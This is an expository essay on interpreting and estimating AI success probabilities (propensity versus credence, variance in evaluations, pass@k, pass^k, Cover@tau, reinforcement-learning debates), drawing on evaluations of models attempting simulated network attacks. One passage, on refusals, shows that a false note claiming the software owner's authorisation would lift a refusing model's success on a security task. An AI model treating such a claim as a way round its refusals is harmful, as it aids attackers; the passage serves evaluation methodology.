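Li and Ni's software always chose the highest-scoring answer option, so repeating a prompt gave the same answer. For one question under one configuration, *p* was therefore 0 or 1, and figures like 88.5% come from averaging over questions and configurations. The experiment shows how much a success rate can depend on the conditions even without random sampling.

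Li and Ni compared 270 pairs of models across four benchmarks, and in 221 of them the same model was clearly better with and without examples. The ranking clearly reversed in 16 pairs, 15 of which involved Llama-3.2-3B. When they averaged the two conditions, they found a single winner in 15 of the 16 reversals, so even an accurate average can hide the fact that the better model depends on the condition.

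Li and Ni's remedy is to decide before the analysis which conditions a claim will name and which it will average over. They separate results for prompts with and without examples because papers usually report this condition, and they average over the order of the answer options because papers rarely report it. They recommend keeping conditions apart when in doubt, because the only drawback is that finding a clear winner takes more data.

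Suppose a model succeeds with probability 0.6 on one prompt and 0.2 on another. If a quarter of its users write the first prompt and the rest write the second, a randomly chosen user succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.3. All three figures are correct, but each describes a different system. The 0.3 depends on which prompts the users write as well as on the model, and it would rise if a prompting guide led more of them to write the first prompt.

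The success probability *p* is a real property of the system, even though it varies with the conditions. Similarly, a car uses more fuel per kilometre in town than on a motorway, and both figures are facts about what the car does in those conditions. The reference class problem is a good reason to distrust a success rate reported without its conditions.

### Probabilities that run backwards

Another objection is that propensities don't obey the ordinary laws of probability. It is known as Humphreys' paradox, after the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who published it in 1985. One of those laws, Bayes' theorem, lets us reverse a conditional probability:

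Pr(A | B) = Pr(B | A) × Pr(A) / Pr(B)

Propensities seem to work only forwards in time. Humphreys, in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*, describes photons travelling towards a half-silvered mirror, which lets some through and reflects the rest. A photon that reaches the mirror has a propensity to pass through it, but it makes little sense to say that a photon that has passed through has a propensity to have reached the mirror.

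Backward probabilities arise with language models too. Suppose a model makes a certain slip early in 20% of its runs. It fails in 80% of the runs with the slip and in 25% of the rest, so it fails in 36% of runs overall. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a failed run contained the slip is 0.16 / 0.36, or about 44%. The failure had no tendency to cause the slip, so the 44% isn't a propensity.

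Over many runs, about 44% of the failures would contain the slip, and this is still a fact about the set-up. That suggests that the long-run version avoids the paradox. Suárez (2014), in *A Critique of Empiricist Propensity Theories*, argues that Gillies's version faces a variant of it, because Gillies identifies propensities with probabilities. We can instead use "propensity" for what generates the outcomes, here the weights and sampler acting on a prompt, and "probability" for the resulting numbers. Some of those probabilities are of earlier events given later ones, such as the probability that a failed run contained the slip. This matters little for a capability claim, which concerns the probability that a run will succeed given its prompt.

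### Whose propensity it is

Peirce would have assigned the success probability to the model, as he assigned a die's probabilities to the die. Popper assigned such probabilities to the whole experimental setup, and his view fits the evidence better. In the example with the answer 25, the weights gave "25" a probability of 0.25, and a different token may have had a higher one. If so, a greedy sampler would choose that token every time, and if the token began a wrong answer, *p* would fall from 0.3 to 0 with no change in the weights.

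The weights still matter, because they determine *p* for every combination of prompt, sampling settings, tools and budget, as long as the tools themselves stay the same. The set-up determines which of these probabilities applies, so "Mythos Preview has a 30% chance of completing the attack" is shorthand for a claim about Mythos Preview in AISI's set-up.

The distinction also helps explain why Harding and Sharadin treat the model as the function that the weights compute. Their definition depends on whether there are *some* conditions under which the model reliably succeeds when it tries, which is a question about the whole family. A buyer who will use the model in one particular product has a question about one member of that family, and the two answers can differ.

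### What AI evaluators call a propensity

The success probability of a set-up is a propensity in Popper's sense, but people who test AI systems use the word for a behavioural tendency, such as a model's tendency to flatter its users. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a systematic tendency in what a model does, such as a bias or a preference for a certain style. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what a system can do, its capability, from what it tends to do, its propensity. It cites the European Union's 2025 code of practice for AI as one of several sources that recommend considering such tendencies.

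Romero-Alvarado and colleagues separate capabilities from behavioural tendencies mathematically. More of a capability never hurts, so they model the chance of success as a curve that only rises:

Pr(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the system's level of capability, *b* is the difficulty of the task, *a* sets how steep the curve is, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. With a behavioural tendency, both too little and too much can cause failure. They therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

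Pr(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, *l* and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, and *A* scales the curve so that its peak is 1.

One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second is the best bet on average. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, even if both can calculate these averages.

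To test the model, the researchers instructed language models from six families to show more or less of traits such as risk aversion. The tendencies they estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and using both capabilities and tendencies gave better predictions than using either alone. The instructions changed the models' tendencies, so a behavioural tendency depends on the set-up as well as the weights.

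The tools for measuring tendencies are still rough. Romero and colleagues extended the method to 28 tendencies and had a second language model judge what range of each tendency would lead to the right answer on each test question. The second model's range matched the intended range exactly on only 30.5% of the questions, though both ends of the range were within one step on 83.2%.

A model may tend to answer questions even when it lacks the necessary knowledge. On some benchmarks, half of the questions can't be answered from the accompanying passage, and the right response is to say so. A model that always answers would score at most 50% on such a test, even if it could find every answer that the passages do contain. Whether that is a failure of ability is debatable, because recognising that a passage lacks the answer is also a skill. To find out, a tester could ask the model whether each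 passage contains the answer. If it is usually right, the low score comes from its tendency to answer anyway.

Refusals provide a clearer case. Suppose two models each complete a security task in 30% of runs. The first attempts the task every time and fails when it can't find the flaw in the software. The second refuses in two runs out of three but succeeds in 90% of the runs where it attempts the task. The two models have the same propensity to succeed in Popper's sense, and they would rank equally in a table of success rates.

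Suppose the user adds a truthful note saying that the software's owner has authorised the test. The first model still succeeds in 30% of runs. The second now refuses only one run in ten, and its success rate rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. A tester who recorded only the original 30% would have badly underestimated what the second model could do for an attacker, who could write the same note and lie. The tester could have seen the difference between the models by reading the failed runs, because a refusal looks nothing like a failed search for a flaw.

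## Success probability as an observer's degree of belief

On the second main reading of probability, "*p* = 0.3" expresses the speaker's credence, or degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, that the next run will succeed. Two people can therefore give the same model different success probabilities on the same task without either being mistaken. One person's credence can also change while the model stays the same. For example, a tester who reads the failed runs and finds refusals among them will expect more of the model than she did before.

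### Beliefs as bets

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed this view in the 1920s, and both measured beliefs with bets. In *The subjective theory*, Gillies describes a version in which the tester first names a number *q* as her probability that the next run will succeed. An opponent then chooses a stake *S*, and the tester pays *qS* for a bet that returns *S* if the run succeeds. The opponent can make *S* negative, which puts the tester on the other side of the bet. Since the tester doesn't know which side she will be on, she has no reason to name a number above or below her actual degree of belief.

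Bets also give a reason for credences to obey the laws of probability. If the tester gives success 0.4 and failure 0.5, the opponent can set both stakes at −$100. The tester then receives $90 but must pay out $100 whatever happens, so she is certain to lose $10. Credences are coherent if no combination of bets based on them guarantees a loss, and Ramsey and de Finetti proved that credences are coherent exactly when they satisfy the usual axioms of probability.

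Coherence is a weak requirement. A tester could coherently be 99% sure that GPT-2 will complete AISI's network attack. De Finetti had his students bet on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best, because he knew the most about football. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, subjectivists of de Finetti's kind add to coherence only a rule for learning, called conditioning: after learning *E* and nothing more, your credence in any statement should become your previous credence in it given *E*.

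### Matching credence to chance

David Lewis wanted a stronger link between beliefs and the world. He accepted both credences and objective chances, and Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), connects them with what he calls the Principal Principle. In a simplified form, it is

*C*(*A* | ch(*A*) = *x*) = *x*

Here *C* is a reasonable person's credence at the start of inquiry and ch(*A*) is the chance of *A*. If you are sure that a run has a 0.3 chance of success, and you know nothing about how it turned out, your credence that it succeeds should be 0.3.

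Lewis argues for the principle with a short questionnaire. In one case, you are sure that a coin is fair, although it has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses. Lewis says your credence that it will land heads next time should still be 50%, because the earlier tosses bear on the next one only through what they reveal about the chance, and you have already made up your mind about that. (He grants that making up your mind may be unreasonable.) But if the coin is then tossed and a fairly reliable witness tells you it landed heads, your credence should be close to 100%. Lewis calls the earlier tosses admissible evidence and the witness's report inadmissible. For a language model, the results of earlier runs are admissible evidence about the next run, while seeing part of that run's finished output is inadmissible.

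People are rarely sure what the chance of an event is. In Lewis's last question, you give 27% credence to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% to a chance of 35%, and 51% to a chance of 80%. Your credence in heads should be the weighted average, 0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80%, which is 62%. The chance is not 62% under any of the three hypotheses, so you can have the right credence and still be certain that it differs from the chance.

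Chances in Lewis's sense also change over time. Someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork may have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. That could fall to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns and recover to 78% by 11:45. The cliff tokens that Ko and colleagues found lower a model's chance of success in the same way. Lewis thinks that people who mention "the" chance without giving a time usually mean the chance at the start, which is also how evaluators use *p*.

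### Recovering *p* from beliefs about runs

De Finetti did not believe in chances, and his slogan was "probability does not exist". On his view there is no unknown *p* to estimate, so he had to explain what testers are doing when they run a model many times to estimate one.

His explanation relies on exchangeability. Your beliefs about a series of runs are exchangeable if you think the order of the results doesn't matter, so that you give success-success-failure the same credence as failure-success-success. De Finetti proved that if your beliefs about an endless series are exchangeable, your credence in any particular sequence of *n* results with *s* successes has the form

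Pr(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dμ(θ)

Here θ ranges over the possible success probabilities, and μ is a set of weights that add up to 1. Poirier's *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (2010) describes the result as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. You bet exactly as you would if you thought the runs were tosses of a coin with an unknown bias θ and μ gave your credences about that bias, but you don't have to believe there is any such bias. In his 1974 preface, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* reprints in part, de Finetti calls the theorem a bridge between his approach and the older one.

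The simplest weights are uniform, so that every θ from 0 to 1 counts equally. The formula then gives a credence of 1/2 that the first run succeeds and 1/3 that the first two both do. After one success, your credence in a second is therefore (1/3) / (1/2), or 2/3. After *s* successes in *n* runs, your credence that the next run succeeds is (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). The theorem thus allows you to learn from earlier runs. Someone who gave every run a credence of 1/2 and treated the runs as independent would still have a credence of 1/2 in the next run after a thousand failures.

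Two people can also have the same credence but different weights. Suppose a newcomer has uniform weights, and a tester started with the same weights but has since seen 500 successes in 1,000 runs. Both have a credence of 0.5 that the next run will succeed. If it fails, the newcomer's credence drops to 0.33 and the tester's stays at 0.50. A credence of 50% can therefore mean that someone knows the model is unreliable or that they know nothing about it, and anyone making a capability claim should make clear which.

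Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?* (2025), doubts that reasonable beliefs are exchangeable. If a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails and so on for 20 tosses, he expects heads next, because the results look as though something other than chance produced them. After the same ten heads and ten tails in a jumbled order, he favors neither. Order matters to testers for the same reason, since five failures followed by five successes would make a sensible person suspect that the company had updated its model halfway through.

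Schwarz suggests a repair in which you divide your credence between patterned and patternless hypotheses and apply de Finetti's theorem to the patternless part. A tester who runs the weights on her own computer and gives each run a new seed can have very little credence in the patterned hypotheses. But her reason for ignoring the order is a fact about the set-up, that every run starts afresh from the same weights and prompt. A believer in propensities can therefore fairly reply that de Finetti has explained how to reason about *p* without showing that *p* doesn't exist.

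### Two models with the same average

Suppose model A always solves 50 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark and never solves the other 50, while model B solves each task with probability 0.5. If someone picks a task at random and you know nothing else about it, your degree of belief that the model will solve it should be 0.5 for both A and B.

For B, the 0.5 is also the model's propensity to solve that task. A's propensity is 1 on half of the tasks and 0 on the rest, so for A the 0.5 reflects only your ignorance of which kind of task you have. After solving the task once, A is certain to solve it again, while B's chance is still 50%.

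In general, the probability of a second success on the same task, given a first, is

E(*p*ᵢ) + Var(*p*ᵢ) / E(*p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the success probability on task *i*, E is the average over tasks, and Var is the variance, which measures how widely the *p*ᵢ are spread. For A, the variance is 0.25 and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1. For B, the variance is zero and the formula gives 0.5.

Real models fall between the two. *EarthRecord*, which tests models on questions about satellite images, asked every model each of its 226 answerable questions three times. The last two rows of this table follow from the counts above them.

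| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on one pass | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| Questions right in all three passes | 193 (85.4%) | 42 (18.6%) |
| Questions right in one or two passes | 13 | 100 |
| Questions never right | 20 | 84 |
| Chance that another pass is right, after a right answer | 98% | 64% |
| Chance that another pass is right, after a wrong answer | 17% | 25% |

Opus 5.5 is close to model A. If it had an 88.8% chance on every question, as a model like B would, we would expect mixed results on about 67 questions, but only 13 were mixed. An observer can therefore learn a lot from one pass about how it will do on the same question again. A credence of 89% should rise to 98% after a right answer and fall to 17% after a wrong one.

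GPT-6 Luna is closer to the middle. A model with a 40.4% chance on every question would be right on all three attempts for about 15 questions, wrong on all three for about 48, and mixed on the other 163. Luna had more questions than that in both the all-right and all-wrong groups, so some questions are clearly harder for it than others. Even so, after it answers a question correctly, we should expect it to get the same question wrong about one time in three.

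A single choice can determine whether a model answers correctly in a given pass. When asked whether a site's winters have had fewer snow days since 2013, GPT-6.1 Sol took winter to mean December to February in one pass and got the answer wrong. In the other two passes, it used a longer season and got it right. Among the six leading models, 35% of wrong answers were on questions that the same model answered correctly in another pass.

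### What more runs can and can't reduce

Models A and B also differ in how much a tester gains by repeating trials. With *n* tasks and *k* trials on each, the variance of the average score is

Var(score) = [Var(*p*ᵢ) + E(*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)) / *k*] / *n*

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) introduced this split to language model testing, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) applies it to AI agents. The first term comes from the choice of tasks, since a different sample might have been easier or harder. The second comes from random variation between runs of the same task. One trial with success probability *p*ᵢ has variance *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), and averaging *k* independent trials divides that by *k*. More trials per task reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

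For model A, the first term is 0.25 and the second is zero. For model B, the first is zero and the second is 0.25. With 100 tasks and one trial on each, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 5 percentage points for both models. With ten trials on each task, B's standard error falls to 1.6 points, while A's stays at 5.

Miller considers an intermediate case, where the *p*ᵢ are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The first term is then 1/12 and the second is 1/6 divided by *k*. Compared with one trial per task, two trials cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds.

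The EarthRecord counts allow a rough estimate of both terms for the two real models. With a single pass, run-to-run luck accounts for about 60% of the variance in Luna's score but only about 20% for Opus 5.5. Unlimited passes over the same 226 questions would lower Luna's standard error from 3.3 points to about 2.0, and Opus's from 2.1 to 1.9. Repeating the test is therefore well worth it for Luna, but the money would be better spent on new questions for Opus.

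A common mistake is to count every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulate 20 tasks with 20 runs each and get an average score of 48%. Treating the results as 400 independent pieces of evidence gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3. Treating related questions as independent also understates the standard error. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the naive one.

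All this assumes that the tester wants to know about tasks beyond the benchmark and the benchmark is a fair sample of them. If she cares only about these 100 tasks, the first term disappears, and model A's score of 50 is exact after one pass. Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra runs can't correct a benchmark whose mix of tasks is unlike the work people want done.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove the second term. Suppose the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0, it always gets the questions above 1/2 right and those below 1/2 wrong. The second term vanishes, but the first triples from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total is the same as for a single run at temperature 1. The tester can also no longer reduce the total with repeated runs, because she has turned a model somewhat like B into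 one like A. When the answer is a single token, it is better to read the probability of the right token directly, which removes the second term without changing the model.

### Three successes in ten, and six in ten

AISI's simulated network attack is a single task, so the only question is how well we can estimate *p* from ten attempts. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts, and a later checkpoint (saved state) of the model finished it in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished it in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

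If an observer starts with uniform credences about *p* and then sees three successes and seven failures, Bayes' theorem makes their credence in each possible value θ proportional to θ³(1 − θ)⁷. The average of θ, weighted by credence, is 4/12, or 33%, and 95% of the credence lies between about 11% and 61%. For six successes in ten trials, the average is 58% and the interval is about 31% to 83%.

These intervals differ in meaning from the range of 7% to 65% that the usual method gives for three successes in ten. That range is a confidence interval, which needs no prior credences and comes from a procedure that captures the true *p* at least 95% of the time, whatever *p* is. The interval from 11% to 61% means that someone who began with uniform credences should now be 95% sure that *p* lies inside it.

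The results give some evidence that the later version has the higher *p*, even though the intervals for the two versions overlap a great deal. Someone who starts with separate uniform credences about each version's *p* should end up about 90% sure of this. Other evidence should raise that figure. The later checkpoint also completed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while the first version could not complete it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one of April, so a real improvement between checkpoints would not be surprising.

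Both intervals apply only to attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit. AISI finds that recent models gain the most from larger budgets. The interval from 31% to 83% accounts for luck in ten attempts but not for a larger budget, so with a billion tokens the later checkpoint's *p* could easily be above 83%.

The uniform starting point is a choice. The attack has 32 steps, and someone equally ignorant might instead spread their credence evenly over the chance of getting through each step. If that chance is the same for every step and the steps are independent, *p* is that chance raised to the 32nd power, and half of this person's credence goes to values of *p* below one in four billion. Gillies explains that older theories of probability needed a rule for choosing the right kind of ignorance, and that subjectivists don't because they allow different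 people to start from different credences. The choice matters little here. After three successes in ten attempts, the person who thought about steps gives the next attempt a 27% chance of success, while the person who began with uniform credences about *p* gives it 33%.

### When every attempt fails

Starting points matter much more when there are no successes. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a *p* of up to about 26% at 95% confidence, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. After these failures, the person with uniform credences gives the next attempt a 1/12 (8%) chance of success, while the person who thought about steps gives it 0.3%. They nearly agreed after three successes, but their estimates now differ by a factor of about 30, and they can't determine who is right from the ten failures alone.

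The textbook formula for the standard error of a success rate, √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*k*), is misleading here. Because the observed rate *p̂* is zero, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the tester had proved success impossible. Milletarì and Kundu warn against this reading. Lowering the upper limit on *p* to 1% would take 299 failures in a row, or about 30 billion tokens for one task at 100 million tokens per attempt.

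Failures are more informative when a model is consistent. In EarthRecord, when Opus 5.5 had got a question wrong twice, it had about a 5% chance of getting it right on the remaining pass. For Luna, the chance was 17%. A single failure would be conclusive for a model exactly like A.

AISI first reported that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. It added that the model wasn't necessarily bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes before them. The later checkpoint then succeeded in three of ten attempts. If the first version had also had ten attempts, and *p* had been the same for both, there would still be about an 11% chance that all three successes would come from the later one. The model probably did improve, but "could not complete" was always compatible with a substantial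 *p*.

### How the two readings differ in use

If a tester runs a model another hundred times, *p* changes with every run if it is her credence, but stays the same if it is a propensity, which the new results only help her estimate. The arithmetic can be the same in both cases, since someone who believes in propensities may also have credences about their values. Lewis recommends this combination, and it suits language models well, because the set-up has a success probability and evaluators have credences about what it is.

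The readings differ again when the seed is fixed. Lewis writes, "What's past is no longer chancy." If an evaluation finished overnight and nobody has read the log, the chance that run 7 succeeded is already 0 or 1, but a tester who knows that *p* was 0.3 should still have a credence of 0.3 that it did. The same is true when a stored seed determines the result but nobody has worked out what it is. The tester gives 30% credence to a chance of 1 and 70% to a chance of 0, and the weighted average is 0.3.

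A fixed seed also changes what she should expect when she repeats a task. If each task has one stored seed, model B behaves like model A, and one success on a task makes the next certain. A tester who doesn't know the seeds are fixed would mistake this for reliability and wrongly expect the same consistency when users run the model with their own seeds.

A set-up has some propensity to succeed even on a task that nobody has tried, but that propensity is unknown. An observer can form a credence right away, but has to base it on other tasks and on how closely they resemble the new one. In EarthRecord, the six leading models were right in all three passes on 92.0% of the questions that they could compute directly from the data, and on 61.1% of those that required them to make a map from images. Someone who learns that the next question requires such a map should lower their credence sharply,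 even though the model's chance of answering it hasn't changed. AISI's simulations had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network, and a credence about that has to rest largely on judgment.

The choice of reading matters most in practice when evaluators disagree. Imagine a sceptic who initially expects a 10% success rate and an optimist who expects 90%, each about as firmly as if they had already seen ten runs. After three successes in ten attempts, the sceptic's credence in the next success is 20% and the optimist's is 60%. If *p* is a propensity of the set-up, at least one of these credences is a poor estimate of it. For de Finetti, both credences are acceptable, because both people are coherent and have updated correctly on the evidence.

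Ramsey gave subjectivists a way to judge some degrees of belief better than others. He held that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is generally the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. By that standard, the optimist's degree of belief is poor if the model keeps succeeding three times in ten. The sceptic and the optimist will also come to agree if they keep testing. After 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the sceptic is at 29.8% and the optimist at 30.6%. Lewis notes that large samples have this effect unless someone's starting credences are hopelessly biased. But the two will agree only about the task they tested. If they also disagree about defended networks, a thousand more runs against an undefended one may barely reduce that disagreement.

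## One success in many attempts, or success in every attempt

Two people can agree that a model succeeds in 30% of trials and still disagree about whether it can do the task, because they would use it differently. A programmer who can throw away bad attempts may need only one success in ten. A factory that runs the model on the same safety check ten times a day needs all ten to succeed. Evaluators have a measure for each case. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If the trials are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

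pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

With one trial, both are equal to *p*. With ten, they are far apart unless *p* is very close to 0 or 1.

| Success probability *p* | At least one success in ten (pass@10) | Ten successes in ten (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.00000001% |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 90% |

The 30% row matches Mythos Preview's three successes in ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack. Those results are compatible with a *p* from 7% to 65%, so pass@10 could be from about 50% to nearly 100%. Pass^10 would be at most about 1.4%, so we can safely say that the model can't complete the attack every time.

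For a whole benchmark, evaluators calculate either measure for each task and then average the results. Two models with the same average score can differ widely on these measures. Model A, which always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, scores 50% on both measures for any *k*. Model B, which solves every task half the time, has a pass@10 of 99.9% and a pass^10 of 0.1%. Over the three runs of the EarthRecord test, Claude Opus 5.5 had a pass@3 of 91% and a pass^3 of 85%, while GPT-6 Luna had 63% and 19%.

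### Estimating pass@k

To estimate pass@5, a tester could run a model five times, note whether any run succeeded, and repeat the whole exercise many times. It is cheaper to run the model *n* times, count the *c* successes, and calculate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, trace this formula to a 2021 paper by Chen and others on Codex, OpenAI's early model for writing code. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* are all failures. With three successes in ten runs, there are C(7, 5) = 21 ways to pick five failures and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five runs, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.

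Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ gives only 83%. This simpler method gives estimates that are too low on average. Suppose *p* is 0.5, so pass@2 is 75%, and a tester makes two runs. A quarter of the time both fail, half the time exactly one succeeds, and a quarter of the time both succeed. In these three cases the simpler method gives 0, 75 and 100%, for a weighted average of 62.5%. Chen's formula gives 0, 100 and 100%, for the correct weighted average of 75%.

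An estimate that is right on average can still be very rough. If *n* and *k* are both ten, the formula gives 100% if any attempt succeeds and 0% if none does, so *n* should be well above *k*. The same counting method estimates pass^k as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). For AISI's ten attempts, the estimate of pass^2 is 3/45, or about 7%.

Jiang and colleagues found software that misuses the formula by setting *n* to the number of tests a single program must pass. A program that passes four of its ten tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes two of its five tests gets 100%, though neither program works. With simulated agents, misusing the formula gave scores of 96 to 98%, while using it correctly gave 0 to 12%.

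Jiang and colleagues call the corrected figure "reliability@k". The name is unfortunate because the formula still gives the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which rises with *k* however unreliable the agent is. They argue that an engineer runs a coding agent once and needs it to work, and pass@1 measures that.

### Cover@tau

In a different paper also titled *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) propose a measure with an explicit reliability threshold, Cover@τ (tau), which is the share of tasks that a model solves with a probability of at least τ. Suppose a model's success probabilities on a benchmark's four tasks are 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. Cover@0.8 is 25%, because only the first task qualifies, and Cover@0.2 is 50%. Pass@100 is 91%, because with 100 attempts the model almost certainly solves the first three tasks and has a 63% chance of solving the last.

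Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. The proof starts with one task. As τ goes from 0 to 1, the expression 1 − (1 − τ)ᵏ climbs from 0 to 1, and its slope at each point is *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding up the slope from 0 to *p* gives the height at *p*:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ = ∫₀ᵖ *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ

The left side is the task's pass@k. On the right, a threshold τ contributes only if *p* is at least τ, which is also the condition for the task to count towards Cover@τ. Averaging over all the tasks therefore gives

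pass@k = ∫₀¹ *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ Cover@τ dτ

The weights *k*(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ add up to 1. When *k* is 1, all thresholds count equally and pass@k is the ordinary average score. When *k* is 10, half the weight falls on thresholds below 6.7% and only 0.1% on thresholds above 50%. When *k* is 256, half the weight falls on thresholds below 0.27%. As *k* grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success. This is the bare-possibility reading of "can", under which even UNIFORM, the random token generator, can do almost anything.

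The same steps work for pass^k, with weights of *k*τᵏ⁻¹ that are concentrated at high thresholds. When *k* is 10, half the weight falls on thresholds above 93%. Pass@k and pass^k thus summarize the same curve, which contains more information than either. If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every *k*. The reverse isn't true, since a model can lead on pass@k for every *k* and still solve fewer tasks reliably.

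### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The choice between these measures matters in a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method companies use to train models to reason. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Average scores rise a great deal. The dispute is over whether the trained model can solve problems that the original, or base, model couldn't, or just solves the same problems more often.

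*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. It counts a problem as within a model's reach if any of *k* samples solves it, a use of pass@k taken from work on repeated sampling by Brown and others (2024). The trained models solved more problems when *k* was small, but the base models caught up by the time *k* reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at *k* = 128.

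Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Training raises its success probability on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. The average score rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@100, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, falls from an average of 99% to 50%. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes existing solutions more likely and loses some rare ones. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, can add new solutions.

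A base model given many attempts may reach the right answer by guessing. Dragoi and colleagues tested models on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts, but a program picking among the 30 values at random would have a 97% chance of finding the right one within 100 attempts. Answers on AIME, a harder competition that Yue and colleagues also used, are whole numbers below 1,000. A program guessing at random among those would still have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

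Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning by hand. In a set of school-level word problems, they looked at the questions each model got right at least once but less than 5% of the time. The base model had produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of its 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME, the base model had sound reasoning for five of the six questions they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a solution has to pass a whole set of tests. So the base models really do solve some hard problems on rare occasions, although the AIME counts are too small to show how many of their successes are lucky.

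Dragoi and colleagues also object that a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is unreliable, however good its reasoning was that time. Checking the reasoning by hand doesn't address this objection. They trained a small Qwen model with several methods and tested it on five types of mathematics problem that differed from those in its training. The base model solved 14.9% of the problems with a probability of at least 0.2, but only 1.1% with a probability of at least 0.8. With the best training method, the figures were 33.6% and 23.3%, so the trained model could reliably solve about 20 times as many problems as the base model.

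The threshold can also change which training method looks best. On a set of calculus problems, at a threshold of 0.2, the widely used method GRPO solved 66% of the problems and a variant called KL-Cov solved 62%. At a threshold of 0.8, KL-Cov was ahead, 56% to 49%.

Several papers from 2026 argue that the training can add abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* had already found problems that models failed 128 times before training and often solved afterwards. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems through training, not only the total. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the trained model no longer solved others that the base model had, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. The total can therefore fall even when there are real gains on particular problems.

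Some of that movement could be luck. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts even without training. A second experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence. When training used only problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

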